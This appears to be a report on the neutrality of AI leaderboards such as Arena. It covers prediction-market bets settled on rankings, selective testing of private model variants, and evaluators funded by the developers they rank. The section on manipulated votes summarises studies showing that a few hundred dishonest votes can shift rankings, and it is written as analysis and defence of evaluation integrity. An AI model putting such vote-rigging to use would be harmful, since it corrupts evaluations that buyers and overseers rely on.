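The courts have also not settled who should supervise the industry. Kalshi argues that its sports contracts fall under federal commodities law, while many states regard them as gambling. CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win in fight over who regulates* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court sided with Nevada in August 2026. In October another court allowed Tennessee and Ohio to apply their gambling laws, a ruling that ReadWrite's *Kalshi Prediction Markets Face State Gambling Laws* (2026) describes as adding to a split among the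 courts. New Jersey, supported by 39 other states, has asked the Supreme Court to resolve the question. Tupikova's *Kalshi Tells Supreme Court New Jersey Petition Is Premature* (2026) reports that Kalshi has asked the Court to refuse, arguing that the lower courts should first consider the new CFTC rules. The Court has not yet decided whether to take the case.

### How AI leaderboards came to decide bets

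A settlement source is the published figure that decides who wins a bet or a financial contract. To settle a question as vague as which company has the best AI model, an exchange needs a public figure that neither side of the bet publishes. Polymarket chose Arena's vote-based leaderboard. Because an exchange needs only a public web page, a leaderboard can become a settlement source without its operator seeking the role.

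Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* reproduces the rules of the June 2026 contract. Polymarket would check Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 30 June, with style control off. (Style control is a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting, which can win votes regardless of an answer's content.) The company with the highest-ranked model would win. If two models had the same rank, the higher Arena score would decide, using unrounded decimals if necessary. If the scores also matched, the company whose name came first alphabetically would win, so Google would beat xAI. If the leaderboard was down, Polymarket would wait for it to come back.

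Before the check, 7,380 traders had traded $5 million of these contracts. Polymarket had earned about $3,100 in fees, so its customers had far more money at stake on the leaderboard than it did.

In a smaller contract, traders bet on whether any model will reach a given Arena score by the end of 2026. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, it had attracted 378 traders and $89,000. A model needs to reach the score only once, even briefly. If Arena closed permanently before any model did so, everyone who had bet no would win.

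These contracts give people with no connection to an AI company a reason to move its score. Suppose a trader holds n contracts that each pay $1 if a certain company comes first, and can raise the chance of that by Δp at a cost of c. Doing so pays if

n × Δp > c

With 100,000 contracts, raising the chance from 40% to 60% is worth $20,000. A few extra votes might be enough to do that if two models are almost level, and people have found ways to cast votes dishonestly on Arena. The tie-break makes manipulation especially tempting in a close race, because a lead of a fraction of a point can decide the entire payout.

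A late burst of votes changes an Arena score only slightly, because the score reflects all the votes a model has received. This protection is weakest for new models with few votes, which are often the ones competing for first place.

### What traders did to five-minute Bitcoin contracts

The best evidence that people will move a settlement source for profit comes from cryptocurrency. Dai and colleagues, from Stanford and Singapore Management University, studied 16,073 of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts from February to April 2026. Each paid $1 if Bitcoin ended the five minutes no lower than it began. The settlement price came from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges.

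Anyone who held a contract could try to win it by trading Bitcoin itself just before the close. After the contracts launched, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds before each close. The increase was about 3.9 times as large when the contract was priced near even, because a small change in Bitcoin's price was then most likely to decide the outcome. In those cases, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds. If the traders had been acting on real news, the movement should have lasted.

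The researchers then treated the 10% of contracts with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. A side with at least a 90% chance just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when a late push went against it. This also counts against the most obvious innocent explanation, that market makers were hedging (offsetting their risk), because a market maker has almost nothing left to hedge once a contract is nearly decided.

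The study identifies 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. They made $8.2 million on the manipulated contracts, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million. A lower figure of $1.28 million has also circulated. *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (Heid, 2026), which covers the first version of the paper, describes that figure as ordinary traders' net loss and the $8.2 million as the suspects' gross gains.

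The dollar amounts are less certain than the trading pattern because the researchers chose the suspects partly by their profits. The group probably includes some lucky traders, and choosing winners after the event guarantees that they look successful.

The effect of a rule change is more convincing evidence. The first version of the paper appeared on 30 June 2026, and a month later Polymarket announced that it would settle the contracts on an average price. From 14 August it used the average over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the final ten seconds had only a sixth of its former effect. Late pushes against the favourite then succeeded no more often than in normal trading. Fifteen-minute contracts had shown little sign of manipulation even under the old rule. Their late increase in trading was only about 7%, probably because the price had more time to move well away from the level that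 decided the bet.

Nothing in this evidence suggests that Chainlink favoured anyone. Outsiders can move a settlement source even if it is neutral and combines many independent prices. The much larger size of the Bitcoin market doesn't prevent this either. A typical five-minute contract had a volume of about 105,000 one-dollar shares, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin trading on Binance over the same period. Voting on Arena is free and takes only the voter's time, whereas moving a Bitcoin price requires someone to buy or sell Bitcoin.

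### Insiders and release dates

Someone who already knows a result can profit from betting on it without influencing it. Some employees at Arena, and at the developers that test unreleased models there, know about a strong new model before traders do. If a contract on the model's developer costs 30 cents, an employee who is sure the model will come first can make 70 cents on each contract.

The trade gives the employee a personal stake in when a model is launched or added to Arena, though the trade alone does not change the score. At the developer, the employee might press for a launch before the contract's check time. An Arena employee who chose whether to add the model at 11 a.m. or 1 p.m. on the last day could decide the result without altering any votes.

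In the nearest documented example, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet in December 2025 that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to The Information. The timing raised suspicions of insider trading, but it does not establish who owned the accounts or what the owners knew. More technology companies have since clarified that their bans on trading with confidential information also cover prediction markets.

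There appears to be no documented case of anyone manipulating Arena to win a bet, but this is only weak reassurance. The Bitcoin study could compare every Polymarket trade with second-by-second trading on Binance. A similar study of Arena would need to match the timing of individual votes with the accounts that stood to gain from them.

### What an AI aggregator can copy

An exchange's most valuable feature is that it has no stake in the outcome, provided no affiliate takes one on its behalf. For an aggregator, this means owning no shares in the parties it rates and accepting no payment that depends on a score. Now that people can bet on leaderboards, it also means barring staff from trading contracts that settle on the aggregator's results. The rule should also cover the aggregator's owners and sister companies, since the dispute over Kalshi Trading arose from a separate company in the same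 group as the exchange.

A uniform fee schedule is almost as easy to copy. An aggregator can publish one price for each kind of test and offer the same data, speed and number of attempts to everyone who pays it. This prevents private discounts for important clients, but it still excludes developers who cannot afford the published price. The aggregator also still has a financial reason to please clients who buy many tests.

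Published settlement rules would limit an operator's freedom to time its decisions conveniently. Polymarket fixed the check time, the treatment of ties and the response to an outage before anyone knew who would win. A leaderboard operator could likewise announce when it will add new models and how it will correct mistakes. Corrections can reorder a ranking, as Hugging Face's did, so an operator who could choose whether to publish one before or after a contract's check time could decide which bettors got paid.

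An aggregator cannot copy everything an exchange does. Customers set the price on an exchange, while an aggregator chooses the tests and judges the answers itself, so it has many more opportunities to tilt the result. These three rules also would not have stopped the Bitcoin traders, who needed no help from Polymarket. Averaging the settlement price stopped them, and leaderboards that decide bets could ask exchanges to settle on an average over several days instead of a single check at noon.

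## Chatbot Arena: private testing, unequal data and manipulated votes

Arena, the vote-based leaderboard that settles the Polymarket contracts, began in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project by researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. By its second anniversary, users had cast more than three million votes, and LMArena's *two year celebration* reported over 400 public models and more than 300 tests of unreleased models.

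Those unreleased models led to the best-documented dispute about the neutrality of an AI leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's practices favoured a few large developers. It combined records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of its authors, including the first, work at Cohere, which builds models that Arena ranks. Others work at universities or at the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models on the leaderboard. The paper discloses Cohere's submissions and says the investigation began after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals. The team had a reason to find fault with Arena, so each finding needs checking against its data and Arena's reply.

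### From votes to a score

A user types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer it. The user chooses the better answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking. Voters therefore cannot favour a company merely because they see its name.

A simple win rate would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, which gives each model i a score Rᵢ. The chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

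P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the votes between them, since 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 1/1.56 = 0.64. With a 10-point lead it should win 51.4%, and with a 400-point lead, 91%.

Software then finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable, counting each tie as half a win and half a loss. If A beats B in 64% of their votes and B beats C in 64% of theirs, the software puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. Only the gaps between scores affect these predictions, so Arena fixes the scale by assigning one old model a preset score.

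Arena also adjusts the calculation for known biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its own company's model had written the earlier replies. The second bias would have helped companies whose models people already chat with most. Arena added a term to the calculation to correct for each bias.

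Every score also contains some random error, because a different group of voters would have voted differently. Singh and colleagues show that, for evenly matched models, this error has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points after n votes. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, and 6.3 points after 3,000.

### Private variants and withdrawn scores

Arena removes private tests from the data it releases, so Singh and colleagues collected their own sample. From January to March 2025 they used a script to enter 5,864 comparisons and asked the anonymous models who had built them. (Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so the sample should not have affected the ranking.)

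"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard shortly before Meta released Llama 4 in April, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard and Amazon had 7. The paper found none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate, because a model can misstate who built it and 14 of the anonymous models could not be traced to any developer. The sample also covered the run-up to Llama 4, so Meta might have looked less unusual at another time of year.

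Developers saw the scores of their private variants and could withdraw any variant. Only the model a developer released received a public score. Singh and colleagues call this an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies.

Arena, then still called LMArena, disputed both parts of that charge. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that Arena's rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It says that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and that large laboratories submitted more because they built more. It adds that Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues identified only six. They say that the four on the main leaderboard were part of their own experiment and that Cohere had never tested privately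 before.

The Cohere figure is good evidence that Arena did not reserve private testing for the largest companies, but weaker evidence that everyone knew about the practice. In the same reply, Arena promised that a future version of its policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing version did not. Cohere's researchers say they learned of the practice only after asking Arena about its sampling.

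### What the best of N scores is worth

Suppose a developer submits several copies of the same model under different codenames and publishes only the highest score. Each score equals the model's true score plus random error, and the highest score probably includes an error in the model's favor. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the published score exceeds the true score on average by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error with 10 copies and 2 with 27. Selective disclosure raises bond ratings in the same way when an issuer gets several honest opinions and publishes the best one.

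Variants usually also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in an example by Singh and colleagues, their measured scores after 3,000 votes have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points. The developer gains more from picking the top scorer than it would if the variants were equally good, but most of the gain comes from finding a variant that voters prefer.

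| Variants tested | Expected gain in standard deviations | Identical variants: gain, all from luck | Differing variants: real gain | Differing variants: gain from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 11 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 29 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 38 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 43 points | 4 points |

The row for 27 would describe Meta only if all its variants were candidates for a single release, which outsiders cannot confirm.

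Much of the disagreement over the size of the effect comes from mixing up these columns. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200. They report a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from 10 in another. The first figure requires a standard deviation of 27 points between scores, and the second requires 65. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that the simulation used nothing from Arena's actual results. The objection is fair, and neither figure measures what happened on the leaderboard.

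Arena estimates that luck alone adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points for 50 identical variants, but their approximation is too high for small numbers of variants. The exact calculation gives 14, which is close to Arena's estimate. Thirteen points would raise a model's expected win rate against an equal opponent only from 50% to 52%, but that can still move it up several places in the ranking where scores are close.

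Arena also argues that the bias soon disappears as new users vote. How soon depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If a model enters with 3,000 votes and a score that is 13 points too high by luck, and Arena adds new votes to the same pool, about 8 of those points remain after 2,000 new votes and between 2 and 3 after 12,000. Discarding the old votes would remove the excess immediately. Arena can do this, as it showed in July 2026 when it restated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

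To test the effect of luck on Arena itself, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B in March 2025 under different names, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores did not contradict each other. The margins were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance. Even so, if Cohere had published only the higher score, it would have ranked four places higher than with the lower one, with no improvement in the model.

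They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them. The gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference, but one pair is little evidence of how much variants usually differ.

Arena defends this kind of selection by arguing that any substantial gain must come from a better model and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This is correct when voters really prefer the selected model, and fresh votes will not remove its advantage. The neutrality problem is that a company that tests 27 variants has a better chance of finding such a model than an equally capable company that tests one. Arena voters' preferences may also differ from what a buyer needs.

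Arena first replied, on the social network X, that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases, which prevents developers from simply reporting their highest score. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this missed the most interesting point, since a developer can test dozens of models and then release the one with the highest score. From the unpublished scores, readers could also have judged how consistently a company builds good models.

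### Llama 4 Maverick: a different model from the one released

The Llama 4 case involved a separate problem. Llama 4 Maverick first appeared on the leaderboard, in second place, as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", but Meta released a different version for download. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters, and that Meta had interpreted Arena's policy differently from what Arena expected of developers. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to tighten its rules.

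Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later gave much the same account. He said in a podcast interview quoted by Willison that the released version "has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down".

The score would have described a model that people could not download even if Meta had tested only one variant and Arena had collected a million votes on it, leaving little room for luck. The remedy is to test again with the released model, and this works fully only if the new score replaces the old one. Retesting would not reveal how many other variants a developer had tried.

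### Who receives the data

Private testing also gives a developer prompts from real users. Arena sends each prompt to the models it is comparing, often through the developers' own servers, so a developer that hosts its own model can collect every prompt the model receives. A developer whose model ran on someone else's servers had to rely on public data or ask Arena for up to 20% of the data involving its models. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

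Singh and colleagues estimate each developer's share of the data from the number of comparisons its models took part in. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, 68 times the share of the leading academic and non-profit laboratories.

LMArena said that *The Leaderboard Illusion* understated the share of open models by putting it at 8.8% instead of 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the 8.8% covers only models with fully open-source licences. The paper lists open-weights models such as Llama, which have more restrictive licences, separately at 29.7%. Together the two groups make up about 38.5%, close to LMArena's figure.

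Unequal sampling accounts for part of the gap. On at least one day, one Google model appeared in 52 of the 152 comparisons that the researchers collected, or 34%. An OpenAI model also reached 34%, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the researchers took each developer's highest daily rate, and a company with many models has more chances to record an unusually high one. But a model with a normal share of 10% would be very unlikely to reach a third of the sample by chance. LMArena acknowledges that it favoured some models, and said it showed new and top-voted models more often to collect data quickly and give users better comparisons.

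A neutral rule could produce the same pattern if Arena would show leading models equally often whichever company made them. Arena also reweights votes so that appearing often does not directly raise a model's score, but the companies that already lead still receive more data with which to improve their next models.

**Removed models.** Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing in comparisons by March and April 2025. This happened to 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weights models and 89% of fully open-source ones. The difference is much smaller than the one in data, but removal can also distort scores. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If Arena retires a model early, the model's score doesn't reflect how well it handles the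 newer prompts.

The researchers simulated this with four invented models and two kinds of task. Removing one model halfway through, before the second task became common, changed the final ranking. They had set that model's chance of beating one rival at 10% on the first task and 80% on the second, so the simulation shows that removal can distort a ranking, but not how much it distorted Arena's.

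**Training on Arena data.** Singh and colleagues also trained three otherwise identical small models, using data from Arena for 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with a language model as the judge. The win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, a relative increase of 112% from first to last. On MMLU, a general test of knowledge, scores fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. Training on Arena data improved the judge's ratings of the models' answers to Arena-style prompts without making the models more knowledgeable.

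Arena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the 112% gain does not measure improvement on the live leaderboard. The researchers chose Arena-Hard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That correlation might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts, so Arena is right that the size of the gain does not carry over. The claim that such training helps on the live leaderboard at all is more credible, because users repeat prompts. Of the prompts that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Nobody outside the large developers knows how much they train on this data.

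### Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena has changed several of its rules since the dispute. By October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* stated that developers may test multiple variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints", and set no maximum number. Arena gives each variant a codename, sends the results privately to the developer and removes the variant from the site. The developer can also withdraw a variant early.

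If the developer then releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In its reply to the paper, Arena promised this mark only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and set the threshold at 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every model tested anonymously but no longer specifies how many votes are needed.

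Arena treats the Llama 4 problem more strictly. A developer that wants a score at launch, while its model is available only on Arena, must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. It must also publicly commit to a release within two weeks and keep the model available for at least 30 days. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs.

Singh and colleagues had made five main recommendations. Arena has adopted the last one most clearly.

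| Recommendation | Arena's position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Not adopted; developers receive the results privately and may withdraw variants |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted; the only limit is Arena's capacity |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | Not adopted; Arena may retire a model for reasons such as a newer version or cheaper, better rivals |
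| Choose comparisons that most reduce uncertainty | Not adopted as a fixed rule; sampling of public models is "typically uniform", with adjustments |
| List all the models removed | Adopted for models retired from anonymous comparisons |

Arena still shares conversation data with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve. An earlier LMArena policy capped the sample of votes that these developers received at 20%, but the current policy gives no percentage. At least one of the two models in every comparison must now be public, and at least 20% of comparisons must involve only public models. In April 2026 Arena gave more frequent sampling of new and leading models as an example of a sampling adjustment, but it had removed the example by October.

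A developer could therefore still test 27 variants, withdraw 26 and comply with the rules. Readers would not know how many it had tried, so they could not use the table above to work out how much of its score might be luck. This matters more now that Arena also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

### Manipulated votes

Dishonest voters can move the rankings without help from Arena or a developer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by a team that worked with Arena's developers, found that people could often work out which model had written an anonymous answer. Using a simulated leaderboard with about 1.7 million past votes, the team estimated that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change the leading ranks. In the simulation, moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first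 took 3,127. Lower-ranked models generally had fewer votes and were easier to move.

These figures understate the effort, because Arena chooses which models a user sees. Casting the 696 votes required viewing about 45,000 comparisons, most of which did not include the chosen model. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents more efficient strategies, tested on a similar set of past votes. The Bradley-Terry model links all the scores, so a vote between two models can also affect the rank of a third. In the paper's simulations, a few hundred dishonest votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

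Both teams warned Arena in 2024, several months before publishing. Arena already used bot detection, limits on voting and checks for suspicious voters, and it discarded votes when a model revealed its name. It then began adding user logins and another test to tell people from bots. These measures make an attack more expensive by forcing the attacker to spread votes across more accounts, but they cannot stop somebody from paying many real people to vote. Another proposal is to publish slightly inaccurate scores to expose attackers who copy them, but this would also mislead honest readers.

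In the first of these studies, in January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard, but a careful attacker would try to vote like other users to avoid detection.

The top of a ranking can also depend on a handful of unmanipulated votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. Without those defeats, it would have moved from second place to first. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

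The researchers looked for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would almost never have this effect. The two leading models were also versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores. Sports rankings can be equally fragile. In a set of 109,892 basketball games, removing 17 changed the top team. The result is a good reason not to read much into a narrow lead, but it is not evidence that the voting was dishonest or the method faulty.

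Better questions and more careful judges seem to make the ranking harder to change. On MT-bench, a test with 80 purpose-written questions and expert judges, the researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) to change the leader. However, expert judgements cost more than volunteers' votes, and developers can train on a fixed set of 80 questions much more easily than on whatever Arena's users ask.

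## Evaluators paid by the AI companies they test

Arena earned nothing in its first two years, and by October 2026 investors valued it at $3.1 billion. It grew by selling evaluations to businesses, including the developers it ranks. This resembles credit rating, where bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them, except that Arena's public score is free and the developer pays for a detailed private report. Other evaluators have closer ties to a single company. Meta owns a large stake in Scale AI, which runs leaderboards, and OpenAI owns the 300 questions at the core of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI uses to compare OpenAI's models with those of its rivals.

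### From university project to $3.1 billion company

Arena began as a Berkeley research project funded by grants and donations, including some from Kaggle, Google's data science platform. Arena's founders set up a company, LMArena, in April 2025. The company said at the time that it had not "fully worked out the business model", but it expected AI companies to want neutral and reliable evaluations. It raised three rounds of funding within eighteen months.

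| Date | Lead investors | Amount raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, UC Investments | $100 million | About $600 million | None |
| January 2026 | Felicis, UC Investments | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Over $30 million |
| October 2026 | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million |

The first-round valuation comes from Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. The later figures come from SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

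Arena has earned all its revenue since September 2025, when it launched a paid service called AI Evaluations. The annualised figures scale up a short period of sales to a full year, so $100 million means that customers were spending about $8.3 million a month. They pay according to how many comparisons, votes and prompts they use. Constantin reports that Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, acknowledges that this income is not recurring. A developer can spend less as soon as it has fewer models to test or is unhappy with Arena.

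Along with the October round, Arena released an Alignment Index meant to measure how AI systems deviate from human values in real use. Such an index depends more on the operator's judgement than a vote count does, because someone has to define what counts as a deviation. A bad result could also hurt a developer more than losing a few places in a popularity ranking, since buyers and regulators may read it as evidence about safety.

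### Customers and shareholders

AI companies ranked on Arena's leaderboard fund it as customers but, as far as its investor lists show, not as shareholders. Felicis, the venture capital firm that led the January funding round, says in *Benchmarking and Advancing the Progress of All AI Models* (Senkut, Deng and colleagues) that Arena's customers include "the world's leading model developers". The investors that Arena has named are mostly venture capital firms, along with UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money. LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* lists eight investors for the January round, none of which develops a leading model. LMArena's list for the first round is incomplete, as it ends with "and others".

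The October round added investors somewhat closer to the companies being rated. Salesforce Ventures and Dell Technologies Capital belong to large companies that sell AI products, though neither parent company competes for first place on the leaderboard.

Several of Arena's shareholders have also invested in companies that compete for a high rank on it. Khosla Ventures was one of OpenAI's earliest outside investors, Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion round for Anthropic in March 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz has backed Mistral and xAI. Kedia and colleagues found that Moody's favoured companies in which its main shareholders had stakes, which gives some reason for concern about Arena. Arena's shareholders, however, have backed several rivals, so a higher rank for Anthropic might please Lightspeed and annoy Khosla. Developers that none of these firms has backed, such as university laboratories and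 most Chinese companies, have no Arena shareholder with a reason to object if Arena treats them badly.

Shareholders have limited ways to influence a score. Peter Deng, a partner at Felicis, joined Arena's board as an observer, a role that normally allows attending meetings but not voting. Customers probably deserve more attention, because they deal with the staff who run the tests and can stop paying at any time.

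### What a developer's money buys

A place on the public leaderboard is free. When LMArena launched the paid service, it promised to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method, "regardless of any commercial interest". In an earlier policy, however, LMArena acknowledged that it could not feasibly test every model and that it chose new ones in a "rather ad-hoc" way, according to how much interest it thought they would attract. Choosing which models to admit is therefore one way Arena could help a customer without changing any votes.

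Arena gives paying customers detailed results, samples of user feedback and a guaranteed delivery date. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), a summary of an interview with Angelopoulos, describes the results as a breakdown by area, such as mathematics, coding, following instructions and longer conversations. The guaranteed date helps developers that want to quote a score at a launch. Arena offers flexible prices to non-profit institutions and developers of open-weights models, which should reduce the disadvantage of a small budget.

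It is less clear how much testing a developer gets for free before release. Arena's rules on testing unreleased variants do not mention a price, but according to Sacra, developers also use the paid service for this. If Arena gives paying customers more of its limited testing capacity, they get more attempts at finding a variant that voters like.

A company that pays for detailed results can use them to raise its score, even if Arena does not favour it. Suppose companies A and B have equally good models, and only A pays. A learns from the results that users dislike its model's long answers to coding questions. It shortens them, and its next model scores 15 points higher, enough to win about 52% of its votes against B. Arena has counted every vote correctly, and voters prefer A's new model. This is plausible given the gains that Singh and colleagues got from training on Arena data.

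The name-swap test does not detect this advantage because it holds the evidence fixed, while the payment changes the evidence by changing the model. Whether the advantage is unfair depends on what the reader wants to know. The ranking still works for a buyer who wants the model that Arena's users like best, but a buyer who treats it as a measure of general ability will overestimate companies that can afford more feedback. Publishing the same feedback for everyone would remove both the advantage and much of what Arena sells.

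### Could a customer buy a better rank?

Arena's main defence is that its product would be worthless if developers could buy rankings. According to TBPN Digest's summary, the company argues that accepting even a nine-figure payment for the top place would destroy the platform's value. Sacra similarly describes neutrality as part of the business model instead of a branding claim.

The argument works well against an open sale. As noted earlier, a tilt is profitable only if the gain exceeds p × L, the chance of discovery times the resulting loss. If exposure would wipe out a company worth $3.1 billion, a $100 million bribe is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below about 3%. The chance would be much higher if a visibly weaker model were put in first place, because millions of people use the site and every rival would look for an explanation.

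Small tilts are harder to detect. Suppose Arena could keep a customer worth $5 million a year by adding five points to its score. Five points raise the expected win rate against an equal model from 50% to 50.7%, which no user would notice. Given the margin of error from the previous section, an outsider would need about 19,000 votes on that model to tell a five-point advantage from chance. The penalty for exposure would probably be smaller than for a large tilt, because Arena could present the change as a defensible choice of method. If exposure would cost Arena its entire value, the tilt is profitable only when the chance of exposure is below 0.16%. If exposure would cost a twentieth of that value, the threshold rises to about 3%.

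Investors have already tolerated ambiguous criticism of Arena, which raised its first $100 million in May 2025, shortly after the Llama 4 dispute and *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Neither involved a bought score, and Arena had answers to several of the charges, so they are weak evidence of how investors would react to proof of favouritism.

Customers cannot check much for themselves. They receive samples of feedback on their own models, which might reveal that Arena had understated their scores but not that it had overstated a rival's. Anyone could recalculate the ranking from complete voting records. In its 2025 policy, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year. In its April 2026 rules, Arena promises only "a fraction of the data", although it still maintains that anyone can audit the leaderboard with what it releases. In January 2026, LMArena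 reported 50 million votes since the previous May and 145,000 published comparisons, about 0.3% as many. Outsiders can use a small sample to find a mistake in the published formula, but not to check whether Arena treated the remaining votes the same way.

Arena has not disclosed how concentrated its revenue is, which determines how much one customer matters. Sacra infers from the speed of growth that the early revenue came from a few large customers, mainly leading developers and big enterprises. If Arena's revenue came equally from ten customers, losing one would cost it 10% of its income. By comparison, the twelve arrangers that dominated the SEC's sample of subprime mortgage deals each accounted for slightly less than 7% of the deals, on average. A leading developer can withhold its unreleased models as well as its money, and Arena's users come partly to try those models.

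Competition among the customers provides some protection against favouritism that rating agencies lacked. An agency could give two borrowers a better grade without harming either, but only one model can be first on a leaderboard. If Arena favoured OpenAI, it would hurt Google and Anthropic, which have the money and skill to investigate. The more likely danger is a rule that gives all large customers an advantage, such as quicker listing or more private tests, because the smaller developers that lose out are the least able to investigate.

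No public evidence shows that Arena has changed a score for a customer, but its incentives give outsiders good reason to ask for the full voting records and a list of customers.

Arena sells a newer service called Max, which chooses a model for each prompt, so Arena can now direct business to developers as well as rank them. It also buys access to many of the models on its site. If a developer gave it a discount, that financial benefit would not appear on a list of Arena's customers.

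### Artificial Analysis, Scale AI and Yupp

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests of intelligence, price and speed instead of collecting votes as Arena does. Sacra calls it Arena's clearest competitor for the attention of model buyers. It sells subscriptions to businesses that are choosing AI systems, and it sells private tests to the companies that build them. Its founders have said that nobody can pay for a place on the public site. How much of its revenue comes from each group matters, because subscribers want accurate scores while developers want high ones, but the split does not appear to be public.

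The company can test most released models through the same paid interface that any customer uses, which is an advantage over Arena's private tests. To publish results on launch day, it usually needs early access, which the developer can refuse. A developer that recognises the company's account could also serve it a better version of the model than ordinary customers get. The founders have said they check for this using accounts that do not carry the company's name.

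Scale AI has a more direct conflict of interest. It mainly sells training data to AI developers, and it also runs leaderboards. In September 2025 it launched SEAL Showdown, which ranks models by unpaid contributors' votes from more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Three months earlier, Meta had bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, had left to lead Meta's AI work.

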